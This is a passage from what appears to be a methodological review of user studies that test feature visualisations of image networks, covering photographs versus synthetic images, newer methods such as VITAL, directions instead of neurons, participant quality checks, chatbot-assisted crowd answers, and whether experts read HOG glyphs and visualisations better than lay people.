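| Experiment I | 10 | 45 | Nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
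| Experiment II | 23 | 80 | Nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Experiment II | 23 | 80 | One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Online repeat | 260 | 9 | Nine strong, nine weak | 84% | 65% |

People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images under every form of presentation, but the gap was wider with eighteen images than with one. Seeing all eighteen instead of one raised the score by 18 points with photographs and by only 8 with synthetic images. A plausible reason is that nine photographs of dogs differ in background, pose and lighting, so what they have in common is easy to spot. Nine synthetic images also share textures and colours produced by the optimisation procedure, which can make the relevant feature harder to pick out.

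The score for synthetic images fell from 82% in Experiment I to 72% in Experiment II, although the presentation was the same and the score for photographs barely changed. The nine units chosen for readability in Experiment I explain at most part of this drop. Even if participants had answered every trial on those units correctly, their average on the other 36 would have been (45 × 82 − 9 × 100) / 36 = 77.5%, still above 72%. The rest of the drop may come from the choice of units or from chance. Because the score varied this much, no single percentage here can be treated as the score of feature visualisation in general. The advantage of photographs is much better supported, since it appeared in the laboratory and online, whether participants saw both kinds of image or only one.

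### Hand-picked and random units

Authors usually publish visualisations of units they have selected, so readers can't tell whether the rest of the network looks as clear. Experiment I made it possible to check this because it included nine hand-picked units. Seven came from the overview published by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and Borowski and colleagues chose the other two.

Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones, but whether this difference is statistically significant depends on the test. Borowski and colleagues first compared hand-picked and random units separately for each kind of reference image, using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each participant's two scores. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.59 with photographs and p = 0.18 with synthetic images). They then ran an analysis of variance, which combined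 both kinds of reference image and assumed that scores followed a bell curve, and found a significant effect of hand-picking (p = 0.035).

The results are compatible, because a small effect can be too weak to detect in either half of the data but detectable in the two combined. Borowski and colleagues concluded that any effect is small and that hand-picking is a minor concern. However, their comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each participant saw only nine hand-picked units per condition, so a single answer changed that person's score by 11 percentage points. Scores with photographs were so high that better units could raise them only a little. All nine hand-picked units also came from one of the four parallel branches in each block, while the random units came from all four, so differences between branches could have hidden or exaggerated an effect.

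The task is also easy, since a vague impression of fur can be enough to answer correctly. The result therefore shows only that random units are nearly as easy as hand-picked units to match with extreme photographs, not that their visualisations have equally clear meanings. Readers of a published selection are likely to assume that they do.

### Was the contest fair?

Photographs may have had an advantage as explanations because the query images were also photographs. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, the explanatory photographs and the correct query image are both among those that activate it most strongly, so they may also share lawns, collars and a similar style of portrait. Participants can match the photographs on any of these features, but they can match a synthetic image full of eyes to the query only by the eyes.

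Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so natural queries are the right test. They added that supporters of feature visualisation had claimed it shows more precisely what a unit responds to because it doesn't rely on natural images. If so, this precision should have helped people predict responses to photographs. The reply is convincing for anyone choosing a tool to predict a network's behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether people who saw photographs had understood the unit or had only matched things that tend to occur together.

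The two kinds of image also differ in how strongly they activate a unit. In Experiment I, synthetic images nearly always activated their unit about ten times as strongly as the best photographs, so they showed the unit in a state that photographs never produced. The researchers tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation when the activation reached the level of the photographs. They did not use the resulting images, which had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The experiment therefore compared the two kinds of image as people use them in practice, without isolating the effect of how the images were made.

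A third limitation is that the query images were extreme. Borowski and colleagues chose them to measure the best performance people could reach, and warned that synthetic images might not help with less extreme photographs. The 2023 study of nine networks later supported this warning. When it used less extreme queries, scores fell and synthetic images still helped less than natural ones.

The two laboratory experiments tested only 45 and 80 of the thousands of channels in GoogLeNet, and the online repeat tested nine. The repeat's 260 participants make the result more certain for those nine channels, but adding participants can't show whether it holds for others. Borowski and colleagues also tested only one network and one way of making synthetic images.

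### Covering part of the photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues used their occlusion task to test whether photographs do better than synthetic images through coincidence. If synthetic images separate a cause from what merely accompanies it, people who have seen them should be able to predict what happens when part of a photograph is covered.

They used 18 randomly chosen units from GoogLeNet, two from each block, and prepared each trial as follows:

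1. They took one of the 20 photographs that activated the unit most.
2. They moved a square patch across it, with sides 40% as long as the image's, and measured the unit's activation at every position. The patch had the average colour of whatever it covered.
3. They kept the copy with the lowest activation and the copy with the highest.
4. Participants saw the original photograph, the two copies and, in most conditions, nine reference images, and chose the copy that they thought would activate the unit more.

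The network's leading predictions before and after patching overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the patches did not make the photographs unrecognizable to it.

Each of the five conditions had 50 participants, recruited online. The first group saw nine synthetic images, and the second saw nine natural exemplars. The third saw five exemplars and four synthetic images, in case the two worked better together. The fourth saw exemplars in which everything was blurred except the square that mattered most to the unit. The last group saw no reference images, and none of the groups saw weakly activating images.

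People with synthetic references chose correctly in 67% of trials (the paper's abstract gives 68%), compared with 60% for people with no references. The groups with photographs, mixed references and blurred references all scored between 66% and 67%. Every group with references did significantly better than the group without them, and no other difference was significant.

The references helped, but synthetic images did not help more than photographs, even in a task designed around the supposed strength of synthetic images. The experiment could still have missed an advantage of around five points for synthetic images, because the margins of error were about four points for synthetic images and three to five for the others. That advantage would be much smaller than the one photographs had in the earlier task.

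The blurred condition showed participants where the important area was in every reference image. If people had struggled mainly because ordinary photographs don't show which part matters, this group should have done clearly better than the group with ordinary photographs. It did not, which suggests that the main difficulty was something else, perhaps finding the same feature in the new photograph, or units that have no feature a person would recognise.

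Results for single units fit the second possibility. One late-layer unit, which seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, was easy under most conditions. For most units, accuracy was close to guessing or slightly above it, and for one early-layer unit it was clearly below. Participants also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. In some trials the effects were similar, which left little to predict.

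The size of the patch also limits the conclusion. A square that covers about a sixth of the photograph will often hide both a dog's eyes and its muzzle, so the experiment could show whether people knew roughly where the cause was, but could seldom distinguish an eye detector from a face detector. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that patches of a fixed size and shape restrict precision, and suggest that later studies try more complex changes to the image.

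### Rules of thumb

The group without references scored 60% despite having no information about the unit. Most of these units evidently respond to things that a person would guess anyway. Zimmermann and colleagues tested what such guessing can achieve by applying four simple rules to the same trials:

- Choose the copy whose patch is further from the centre, where photographers tend to place their subject.
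- Choose the copy in which the main object is less covered.
- Choose the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area, such as a blue sky.
- Choose the copy whose patch hides the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze.

The object rule and the uniform-area rule scored highest, at about 63% each. That is slightly more than people scored without references and about four points less than they scored with the best references. A participant could therefore come close to the top score without looking at any explanation, just by asking where the dog is.

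The object rule's score depends on how it is calculated. Three of the authors marked the main object in every trial, and in 58 of the 180 trials they disagreed or at least one was unsure. The researchers replaced unclear answers with coin flips and averaged the three scores, which gave 63%. They note that a majority vote would have given 70%, more than any group of online participants reached. A vote among three people has an advantage over one person working alone, so this doesn't prove that the rule beats the explanations, but it does make the contribution of the reference images look even smaller.

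The same reasoning applies to any study in which units tend to respond to the main object. Compared with guessing alone, the synthetic images would have appeared to add 17 points, but the comparison with the group without references shows that they added about seven. In Experiment I of Borowski and colleagues, the choice of baseline hardly mattered because people without references scored close to 50%. Researchers can't know in advance how well people will score without references, so they have to include that condition.

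### Newer synthetic images

All of these results concern feature visualisations made with a method from 2017. Newer methods produce images that are easier to recognise, and *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested one of them on people. The paper starts from a weakness of the older method, which optimises an image only to raise a unit's activation. If a unit responds to eyes, the method tends to fill the image with them, because twenty eyes activate the unit more than one does.

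VITAL instead tries to make the network respond to the synthetic image as it responds to real ones. For a unit inside the network, it starts from the 50 patches of photographs that activate the unit most. For a unit that represents a whole class, such as "tiger", it uses 50 random photographs of that class. At several layers, the program lists each channel's activations at all positions, sorts them from low to high and averages the sorted lists over the 50 images. It then adjusts the synthetic image to reduce

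L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here, n is the number of positions, aᵢ is the i-th lowest activation for the synthetic image and rᵢ is the i-th lowest in the averaged list. An image with twenty eyes would have too many high activations and a large L. Because the lists are sorted, the eye may appear anywhere in the image. For inner units, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, to keep the grass behind the dogs out of the synthetic image.

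The user study had 58 participants and used two other methods for comparison: MACO (2023), which keeps certain statistics of the image fixed at the average for real photographs, and DeepInversion, which works only for whole classes. In the first of three parts, participants read the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it. In the second, they rated how well synthetic images for an inner unit matched real image patches that activated it. In the third, they described an unlabeled image in a word or short phrase, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name.

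VITAL received far more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods in the first two parts. In the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher, and its fifth-percentile score was close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

These parts do not deserve equal weight. Görgün and colleagues say that the first has the largest implicit bias, because the class name tells participants what the image should show. A person who has just read "tiger" will look for stripes and may find them in an image that would otherwise have meant nothing. Many published figures create the same bias by printing the class name next to the visualisation. The second part replaces the word with photographs, but it asks participants to judge visual resemblance to the kind of patches from which VITAL builds its images, so its design favours VITAL.

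The third part removed the hint, and participants saw only one method's image for each class, so they couldn't carry an answer over from a clearer picture. It is therefore the best evidence that VITAL's images are easier to recognise. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful because, as in the recognition task, an image that faithfully showed a background the network relied on would score poorly. VITAL also steers its class images towards real photographs of the class, which may make the class recognisable whatever the network relies on.

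A second, smaller study comes closer to testing predictions. Görgün and colleagues gave 42 people a version of the occlusion task for four class units and nine inner units of ResNet-50. For the inner units, participants answered correctly in 95.2% of trials with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. If each person judged every unit once, with one of the three methods, participants gave eight more correct answers with VITAL than with MACO, out of 126 for each method. If the answers were also independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

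The oldest method, from 2017, scored 87.3% in this study but 67% in the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, although the task was nearly the same. Different networks, units and photographs must account for most of those twenty points, since the method had not improved. The study had no condition without references, so nobody can tell how much of VITAL's 95.2% score came from its images and how much from easy trials. It also had no comparison with natural exemplars. This is a serious gap because VITAL needs a set of strongly activating photographs before it can start, and a researcher could simply show those instead.

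### Directions instead of neurons

Better images can't help much if the unit they explain has no single meaning. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the photographs but changed what they explained. They compared 80 neurons of ResNet-50 with 80 directions, which are patterns of activity across a whole layer.

The directions came from a method called CRAFT, not from a sparse autoencoder. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT to express the layer's activity on them as a sum of non-negative amounts of ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. They then ranked a larger set of photographs by how strongly each activated that direction, and chose reference and query images from this ranking.

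Of the 560 people recruited for three experiments, 393 passed the checks, and their 15,720 answers were analysed. Each person did the two-image task either for neurons or for directions. In all three experiments, people chose correctly significantly more often for directions, and the advantage grew towards the deeper layers. This agrees with the usual account of mixed units, since it should be easier to see what nine photographs share when they illustrate one thing instead of two.

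However, the result depends on how Colin and colleagues picked the direction. When they instead kept the direction that was most often the strongest across all 2,900 photographs in their set, including many that activated the neuron less, people did no better than with neurons. They report this in an appendix and say that further analysis led them to prefer the first rule. That rule is sensible because it identifies what drives the neuron when it is most active. Even so, the study supports only the claim that some directions are easier to read than neurons, which is narrower than the claim in its abstract, and it does not show how to find those directions without asking people.

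Colin and colleagues also examined whether participants were choosing images by category instead of by the feature a neuron detects. For a neuron that detects fish scales, the top-ranked images will show fish and the bottom-ranked ones may show dogs, so people can answer correctly by choosing the fish. In Experiment II, the researchers used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to control for the categories in the images, though this was possible only to varying degrees. Scores for neurons in the deepest layers dropped markedly, as one would expect if people had relied on categories there, but the overall difference between the experiments was not significant. The researchers consider the problem only partly solved. They also describe their score as a measure of how coherent a set of images looks, and as a loose proxy for interpretability.

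To test whether the network itself uses the directions, they set each one to zero and measured how far the score for the network's prediction fell. In all but one comparison, the score fell further than when they zeroed single neurons. Part of this difference is expected because a direction involves many neurons, so removing it takes away more of the layer's activity.

Experiment III used the design of Experiment II but reintroduced synthetic images, replacing four of the nine photographs on each side of the screen with MACO images. Scores fell significantly, whereas they should have risen if the MACO images contained something that photographs lack. The comparison is slightly unfair to MACO, because its images replaced photographs instead of being added to them and the two experiments used different participants. In the occlusion study, a similar mix of photographs and images from the 2017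 method had worked neither better nor worse than photographs alone.

None of these experiments found a newer kind of synthetic image that beats natural exemplars. VITAL has beaten other synthetic methods, but photographs did better than MACO images in the test that compared them. In their 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues showed MACO images and photographs together in every trial. This is probably close to how a careful researcher would work, but nobody can tell from the scores whether the synthetic images contributed anything.

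## Recruiting expert participants and checking the quality of answers

Scores in these tasks also depend on who took part and how hard they tried. An expert may understand a picture that a lay participant cannot, and people who click at random pull every method's score towards the guessing rate. Researchers' decisions about whom to recruit, what to tell participants and whose answers to discard can each change the result.

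### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have no common definition of an expert. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) and its later version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), tested pictures of what an object detector extracts from a photograph. Many detectors at the time used HOG, which describes an image by the directions of its edges, and researchers usually drew this description as a grid of small black and white strokes. Participants saw a picture of the extracted information and chose the object it showed from 20 categories. The earlier paper compares crowd workers with "experts in HOG", who were PhD students in computer vision. The later one adds that they studied at MIT, the authors' own university.

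These students were a sensible choice for testing whether training makes the diagrams readable. But students from the authors' own field and university may know the authors, their new method and the result the authors hope for.

Borowski and colleagues set a lower bar. To qualify as an expert, a person only had to be familiar with convolutional networks. The researchers then sorted their experts into three levels:

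| Level | Experience |
|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar with convolutional networks but not with feature visualisation |
| 2 | Has heard of or read about feature visualisation |
| 3 | Has used feature visualisation |

Experience with any feature visualisation method counted, including DeepDream, a 2015 technique known for its hallucinatory pictures. The researchers also recorded whether each expert in Experiment I came from computer vision and machine learning or from computational neuroscience. They thought neuroscientists might have an advantage because many work with images optimised to excite nerve cells in monkeys or rodents.

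Each of the two experiments had only ten experts, so some of these subgroups contained a single person. In those subgroups, the effect of experience can't be separated from that person's eyesight, patience or luck. The label "expert" isn't much more informative, since it covers both someone who has made hundreds of feature visualisations and someone who has never seen one.

Other studies rely on what participants report about themselves. Stefanowski describes a survey that asked students and research staff how familiar they were with AI and with explanation methods. People judge their own familiarity by different standards, so a few factual questions about networks would make groups easier to compare across studies.

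### Instructions and pay

To avoid technical terms, Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that a "computer program" had "favorite images" and asked which of the two query images would also be a favorite. Experts received the technical explanation. The first author explained the task to every participant in person and made sure they understood it.

Later studies used similar wording for everyone. In their 2021 occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants which image a machine would favour more. In their 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues told participants that an AI focused on certain "visual elements" and would give three hints about each one. They warned on the welcome screen that these elements were not necessarily about the main object.

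Borowski and colleagues paid experts €15 an hour and lay participants €10, and gave experts more technical instructions. Higher pay for scarce specialists is normal, but these differences make it harder to isolate the effect of knowledge. Higher pay or the technical instructions might have contributed to any advantage experts had, and the simpler wording might have helped lay participants match them. Giving both groups the same pay and wording would rule out these explanations.

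Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to pay online participants $15 an hour. Participants whose data they used earned about $17.69 an hour if they saw reference images and about $12.02 if they did not. Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, or roughly $16 an hour.

### Authors and colleagues as participants

The two experts in the occlusion study were its first authors, who had designed the task and chosen the practice trials. Each of them gave 900 answers, covering all 18 trials for all ten sets of images under all five conditions.

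Zimmermann and colleagues reasonably present these scores as an upper limit on human performance. The two authors understood the question and had every reason to concentrate, yet they scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers. Misunderstanding or carelessness therefore can't explain much of a crowd score as low as 67%.

The limit is not strict, because other people, such as someone who has spent years studying textures, might do better than the two authors.

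The authors' scores are much weaker evidence about how well an outside expert would read the images. An outsider would not know that the researchers had placed the two patches where they reduced the activation most and least, and would not have seen the photographs before. The two authors first marked the main object in every photograph, then answered the condition without references, then the synthetic and natural conditions in opposite orders, and finally the mixed and blurred ones. By the end, they had seen each query image six times.

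This repetition can also make the conditions look more alike. The main trials gave no feedback, so the authors couldn't learn the right answers from them, but anyone who remembers an earlier answer to the same pair of images is likely to give it again. The authors' similar scores therefore add little support to the study's main finding that the kinds of reference image hardly differed. The crowd workers' scores are better evidence because each worker saw only one condition.

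Colleagues who did not design the study have fewer of these advantages, but they may still know what the researchers expect. In a task with right and wrong answers, this knowledge can't make an unreadable picture readable, but it can affect how hard someone tries in each condition. It distorts the results more when participants only rate how clear a picture looks, because nothing prevents them from giving the expected answer. Lab members helped Borowski and colleagues pilot their experiments, which is a good use of insiders. None of the participants in the experiments themselves knew the aim of the study.

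It is hard to keep experts from knowing what a study is testing. Feature visualisations look distinctive, and a person who has made them will recognise them immediately. In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, every participant saw both synthetic images and photographs, so an expert could easily have guessed that the study compared the two.

Hiding a method's name doesn't solve this problem if people can recognise the method from its pictures. In the survey that Stefanowski describes, the team hid the names of three methods, but the methods' programs produced heatmaps in very different formats. This confused people in the pilot study, so the team redrew all the explanations in one style. The change made the explanations easier to compare and probably made the methods harder to recognise. Researchers can't redraw feature visualisations in this way, because their unusual look is part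 of what the study tests.

Expertise also includes familiarity with the method. Someone who has seen many feature visualisations may have learned to ignore the patterns that the optimisation procedure always produces, but may also have formed a firm opinion of the method. Researchers can separate the effects of this skill from those of the opinion only by recruiting experts with different opinions. Few experts are available, and those who have used feature visualisation often work in the groups that develop it or know people who do.

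### Recruiting people with no stake

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) dealt with this problem by adding outsiders. The study tested whether sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than single neurons. For each layer of a vision transformer, the authors drew a random mixture of 640 feature and neuron visualisations. They rated each one as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which type it was.

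They then recruited 16 other people through an online community to reduce bias from their own familiarity with the field. The recruits were undergraduate and graduate students with no specialist knowledge of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Each spent about two hours on the task and was paid the minimum wage. Like the researchers, the students found features easier to interpret than neurons.

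This agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from the authors' interest in it. But it does not show that either group understood the features, since the ratings had no correct answers. The outsiders also saw visualisations that the authors had designed and used the authors' scoring scale. The authors labelled about 6,600 features by meaning and cross-checked one another's labels, which can catch individual mistakes but not an assumption they all share.

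The students also differed from the authors in having no stake in the method and no specialist knowledge. If the two groups had disagreed, the reason could have been either the authors' bias or the students' inexperience. Experts from unrelated laboratories would have shown which it was, but recruiting 16 of them at the minimum wage would have been much harder.

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay participants, so they suggested that future studies could get around the shortage of experts by using larger lay groups. Zimmermann and colleagues cited this finding when they moved their next study online. But researchers can't watch participants work online, so they need other ways to tell whether people understood the task and paid attention.

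### Checks and thresholds

The usual safeguards are practice trials, catch trials and time limits. The table gives the thresholds from two online studies. A dash means the paper lists no such requirement.

| Check | Occlusion study (2021), groups with reference images | Occlusion study (2021), group without them | Six vision transformers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | All four trials in a block correct, within five attempts | – | Four of six trials correct |
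| Catch trials | Two of three correct | Two of three correct | All four correct |
| Time on instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds | – |
| Total time | 90 to 900 seconds | 40 to 900 seconds | Within three standard deviations of the mean |
| Variety of answers | Each side chosen at least once | Each side chosen at least once | – |

Some of these thresholds are easy to pass by luck. With two possible answers, a person who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three catch trials right. The chance of guessing all four practice trials correctly is 1 in 16, but the chance of doing so at least once in five attempts is about 28%. Together, the two checks would admit about 14% of random guessers. The true figure may be higher, because practice trials gave feedback and came from a pool of only ten, so people could remember the answers.

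A time limit based on standard deviations can fail to catch people who rush. In the occlusion study, participants who saw reference images and passed every check took 397 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 146. Three standard deviations below that average is less than zero, so the rule from the 2026 study would have excluded nobody for being too fast. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this problem by setting fixed limits.

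Other precautions keep the comparison between conditions fair. People improve with practice and then get tired, so a method's position in the order can affect its results. Borowski and colleagues therefore counterbalanced the order, showing synthetic images first to some participants and photographs first to others. In Experiment II, experts and lay participants also saw the same images, so neither group had easier ones. Zimmermann and colleagues randomised which side the correct image appeared on. They also made participants click a central button after each trial, so that the mouse never started a trial closer to one image.

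Researchers can also bias a result, even unintentionally, by choosing thresholds after seeing the data. Zimmermann and colleagues report that they fixed their criteria before collecting data, and Colin and colleagues call theirs pre-specified. A preregistration, a dated public record of the planned analysis, lets readers check such statements.

Ethics review is meant to protect participants. An institutional review board approved the 2026 study, and its participants gave informed consent. Borowski and colleagues obtained written consent and followed the ethical standards of the American Psychological Association. Zimmermann and colleagues told workers that completing the task counted as consent to share anonymised data, and paid everyone who finished, whether or not they passed the checks. Paying everyone was fair to people who tried and failed, but it also meant that careless participants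 lost no pay.

### How exclusions change a result

Online studies exclude many participants. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 323 crowd workers and excluded 23%, leaving 250 for analysis. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people in 2026 and excluded about 14%, leaving 377. In their 2024 comparison of neurons and directions, they excluded 30%. The studies used different checks, so these rates don't show which one had the most careful participants.

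Borowski and colleagues used catch trials in which one of the query images was an exact copy of a reference image, so participants who paid attention could answer without interpreting the images. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II. The researchers took this as a sign of good data and kept all participants, including the four who had each missed two catch trials.

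In the occlusion study, by contrast, the catch trials for the groups with reference images asked the same question as the main trials, but about other units, which the two first authors had picked because they considered them very easy. Participants could fail these trials either because they weren't paying attention or because they looked carefully but didn't understand the reference images. The practice trials had the same weakness. Excluding people who fail such trials removes some of those the explanation didn't help, which makes the explanation look more helpful than it is.

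Suppose 100 people see synthetic images. Eighty can read them and score 75%, while the other 20 can't and score 50%, so the average is 70%. If the practice trials screen out the 20 who can't read them, the published score rises to 75%, although the images are no clearer.

The problem is worse when the checks differ between the groups being compared. In the occlusion study, participants without reference images did not have to pass the practice trials, because those trials had no obvious right answer without references. Their group may therefore have included people who would have been excluded from the other groups. This difference could explain part of the seven-point advantage of synthetic images over no references.

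The comparison between synthetic images and photographs is safer because both groups faced the same thresholds. It could still be biased if synthetic images were harder to read, since only more able participants in that group would have reached the main task. Researchers can test for such effects by reporting how many people each check removed from each condition and by repeating the analysis with everyone included. They can also use catch trials that require no interpretation, such as the copied images.

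### Answers written by chatbots

All of these checks rely on the answers coming from a person. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, online participants have been able to pass questions to a chatbot. The studies from 2020 and 2021 predate this problem, unlike the 2026 study.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey of researchers who use crowd workers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text said they had seen AI-generated answers. Most of the 44 had recognised these answers by their writing style. This is weak evidence, because people are poor at telling AI-generated text from human writing. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites research in which human raters did only slightly better than chance.

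For better evidence, Xu and Malkin recorded people's behaviour during a survey about drones and privacy, which they gave to 250 people on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They logged every keystroke, paste and change of browser tab, and used these records to flag answers that a chatbot had probably helped to write. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% for earlier work, so a high approval rate did not rule out flagged answers. The researchers could not confirm that the flagged answers came from a chatbot, but their method is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the platforms.

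The most direct measurement comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly and matched them with the times when these workers completed studies. ChatGPT contributed to 1% of the 712,930 submissions recorded from December 2022 to February 2026, and this share did not rise over time. Although 68% of the workers used it in a study at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

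The 1% figure could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services and the researchers did not have those records. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users. Xu and Malkin's higher rate on Prolific is compatible with this figure, because their survey included open questions, which participants are more likely to answer with pasted text, while the 1% is an average over all kinds of studies.

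In studies of visual explanations, the risk of participants using chatbots depends on the task, and it is highest for the description task of Colin and colleagues. A participant could upload the nine photographs to a chatbot, ask what they have in common and paste the answer. The plausibility score would then measure how well the chatbot interprets the feature. Agreement could also rise, because chatbots' answers are less varied than people's, according to Xu and Malkin.

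Colin and colleagues recruited on Prolific, so chatbot-written answers probably had little effect on their results. If each description had a 10% chance of being written by a chatbot, independently of the others, only 1% of the pairs compared for agreement would have consisted of two chatbot answers. At the 80% rate on Mechanical Turk, such pairs would have made up 64% of the total, and the score would mostly have measured agreement between chatbot answers.

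Participants can also use a chatbot for tasks that involve choosing between images, though this is harder. About half of the affected submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen. Catch trials offer little protection, because a chatbot that accepts images could probably spot a copied photograph, and Xu and Malkin note that language models already pass ordinary attention checks.

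Chatbot answers would usually hide a difference between methods rather than create one. In the online repeat of the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people scored 19 points higher with photographs than with synthetic images. If a chatbot had answered for 10% of participants and done equally well with both kinds of image, the gap would have shrunk to about 17 points. At 80%, it would have been less than four points. A study on a platform where many participants use chatbots could therefore find no difference between two explanation methods even if people understood one of them much better.

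Simple measures can reduce the problem. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged no chatbot use among them. Blocking copy and paste worked less well because it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers' records across many studies, because a few people account for most of the misuse. Rejecting payment rarely deters workers at present. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that a study had prohibited AI and the researchers had made a payment decision.

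Machine learning experts may also use chatbots to answer study questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that heavier users of ChatGPT were more likely to use it in studies, and people who work with AI may well be heavy users. But expert groups are small enough to test in person. Borowski and colleagues seated each participant in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from the screen with their chin on a rest, where they could not easily have consulted a chatbot.

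## Whether experts read visualisations better than other people

Few studies have used questions with right and wrong answers to test whether people who build computer vision systems read pictures of those systems better than other people do. The oldest is a study of HOG diagrams, which researchers relied on before neural networks became the standard method.

### Reading a HOG glyph

HOG, short for histogram of oriented gradients, describes the edges in an image using hand-designed rules. A program divides the image into small square cells and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It then adds up the changes in each cell separately for each of a fixed set of directions. A cell on the outline of a dog's back gets a high total for one direction, while a cell full of fur gets similar totals for many. An object detector built on HOG receives only these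 totals.

The diagram, called a glyph, showed each cell as a small star of white strokes on a black background. Each stroke represented one direction, and brighter strokes meant higher totals. Dalal and Triggs popularised the glyph in 2005, and it became the standard way to visualise HOG.

In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Carl Vondrick and colleagues compared the glyph with inversions, which turn a HOG description back into something like a photograph. Their main method, the paired dictionary, learns from millions of image patches. It builds up pairs of blocks, each consisting of a fragment of an image and the HOG numbers that go with it. To invert a new description φ, the program looks for a short list of amounts α that rebuilds it from the HOG blocks V, and then applies the same amounts to the image blocks U:

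φ ≈ Vα, so the picture is Uα

The researchers took 2,000 image windows, each containing an object from one of 20 categories. They showed each window to three crowd workers, who had first passed a training course and an exam. Participants named the category, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Computer vision doctoral students at MIT did the same task, but only with glyphs.

| Picture | Participants | Correct |
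|---|---|---|
| Glyph | Crowd workers | 19.1% |
| Glyph | Doctoral students | 23.3% |
| Inversion, ridge regression | Crowd workers | 25.8% |
| Inversion, average of similar image patches | Crowd workers | 28.2% |
| Inversion, direct optimisation | Crowd workers | 35.5% |
| Inversion, paired dictionary | Crowd workers | 38.3% |

Crowd workers doubled their score when they saw a better picture. The students' training, by contrast, added about four points, and they still misread more than three-quarters of the glyphs. Specialists had used the diagram for years, yet in most cases they could not tell from it what kind of object they were looking at. They may have used it for other purposes, such as checking that their code ran correctly, but their familiarity with it was no evidence that they could read it.

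Even the four-point advantage is uncertain. The paper gives no number of expert judgements, but its percentages for single categories allow an estimate. The students identified 5.9% of birds, which fits 1 correct answer out of 17. Their 43.8% for bicycles fits 7 out of 16, their 21.4% for cows 3 out of 14, and their 13.6% for potted plants 3 out of 22. If the other categories were similar, the students gave some 14 to 22 answers in each and about 350 in total. The standard error of their score is then

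√(0.233 × 0.767 / 350) ≈ 0.023

This gives a 95% margin of about ±4.4 points, so the students' true rate could have been from about 19% to 28%. The lower end is no better than the crowd workers' score. Several answers came from the same student, so the real margin is wider. But the 15-point gap between students with glyphs and crowd workers with the best inversions is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

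Neither training nor a better picture helped in every category. Students identified 66.6% of television monitors, compared with 35.4% for crowd workers, but they did worse on birds and recognised no sheep or sofas. Much of this is probably luck, because there were so few answers per category. Crowd workers recognised bicycles more often with the glyph (40.5%) than with any inversion, probably because wheels leave a distinctive circular pattern of strokes.

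Vondrick and colleagues concluded that their inversions are more intuitive "even for object detection researchers". This is plausible, but they did not test it, because the students never saw the inversions. Nobody knows whether the students would have kept their small lead if they had seen them.

The inversions also contain information that is not in the HOG description. They are built from a dictionary of elements taken from photographs, so they show what photographs usually contain. When the researchers trained a colour version, it often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG records no colour. Glyphs add no such information. Part of the crowd workers' higher score may therefore come from the general information about photographs in the dictionary, as well as from what HOG preserved.

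### Ten experts and thirteen lay participants

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people at the two-image task, in which participants choose the photograph that activates a unit in a neural network more strongly. They did so even though the images that explain a unit are photographs or resemble them, and so seem to require less training to read than glyphs, which rely on conventions. Their Experiment II compared 10 people familiar with convolutional networks with 13 lay participants.

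The two groups performed similarly (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = 0.44). F compares the variation between the groups with the variation among people in the same group, and chance alone tends to produce values around 1. If expertise made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in 44% of such experiments.

Experts and non-experts both scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between the groups (F(1,21) = 0.4, p = 0.53). The effect of image type was clear (F = 230.2), while any effect of expertise was too small or too variable to detect. The two F values are not directly comparable, because every participant saw both types of image, and comparing scores from the same people is much more sensitive than comparing different people.

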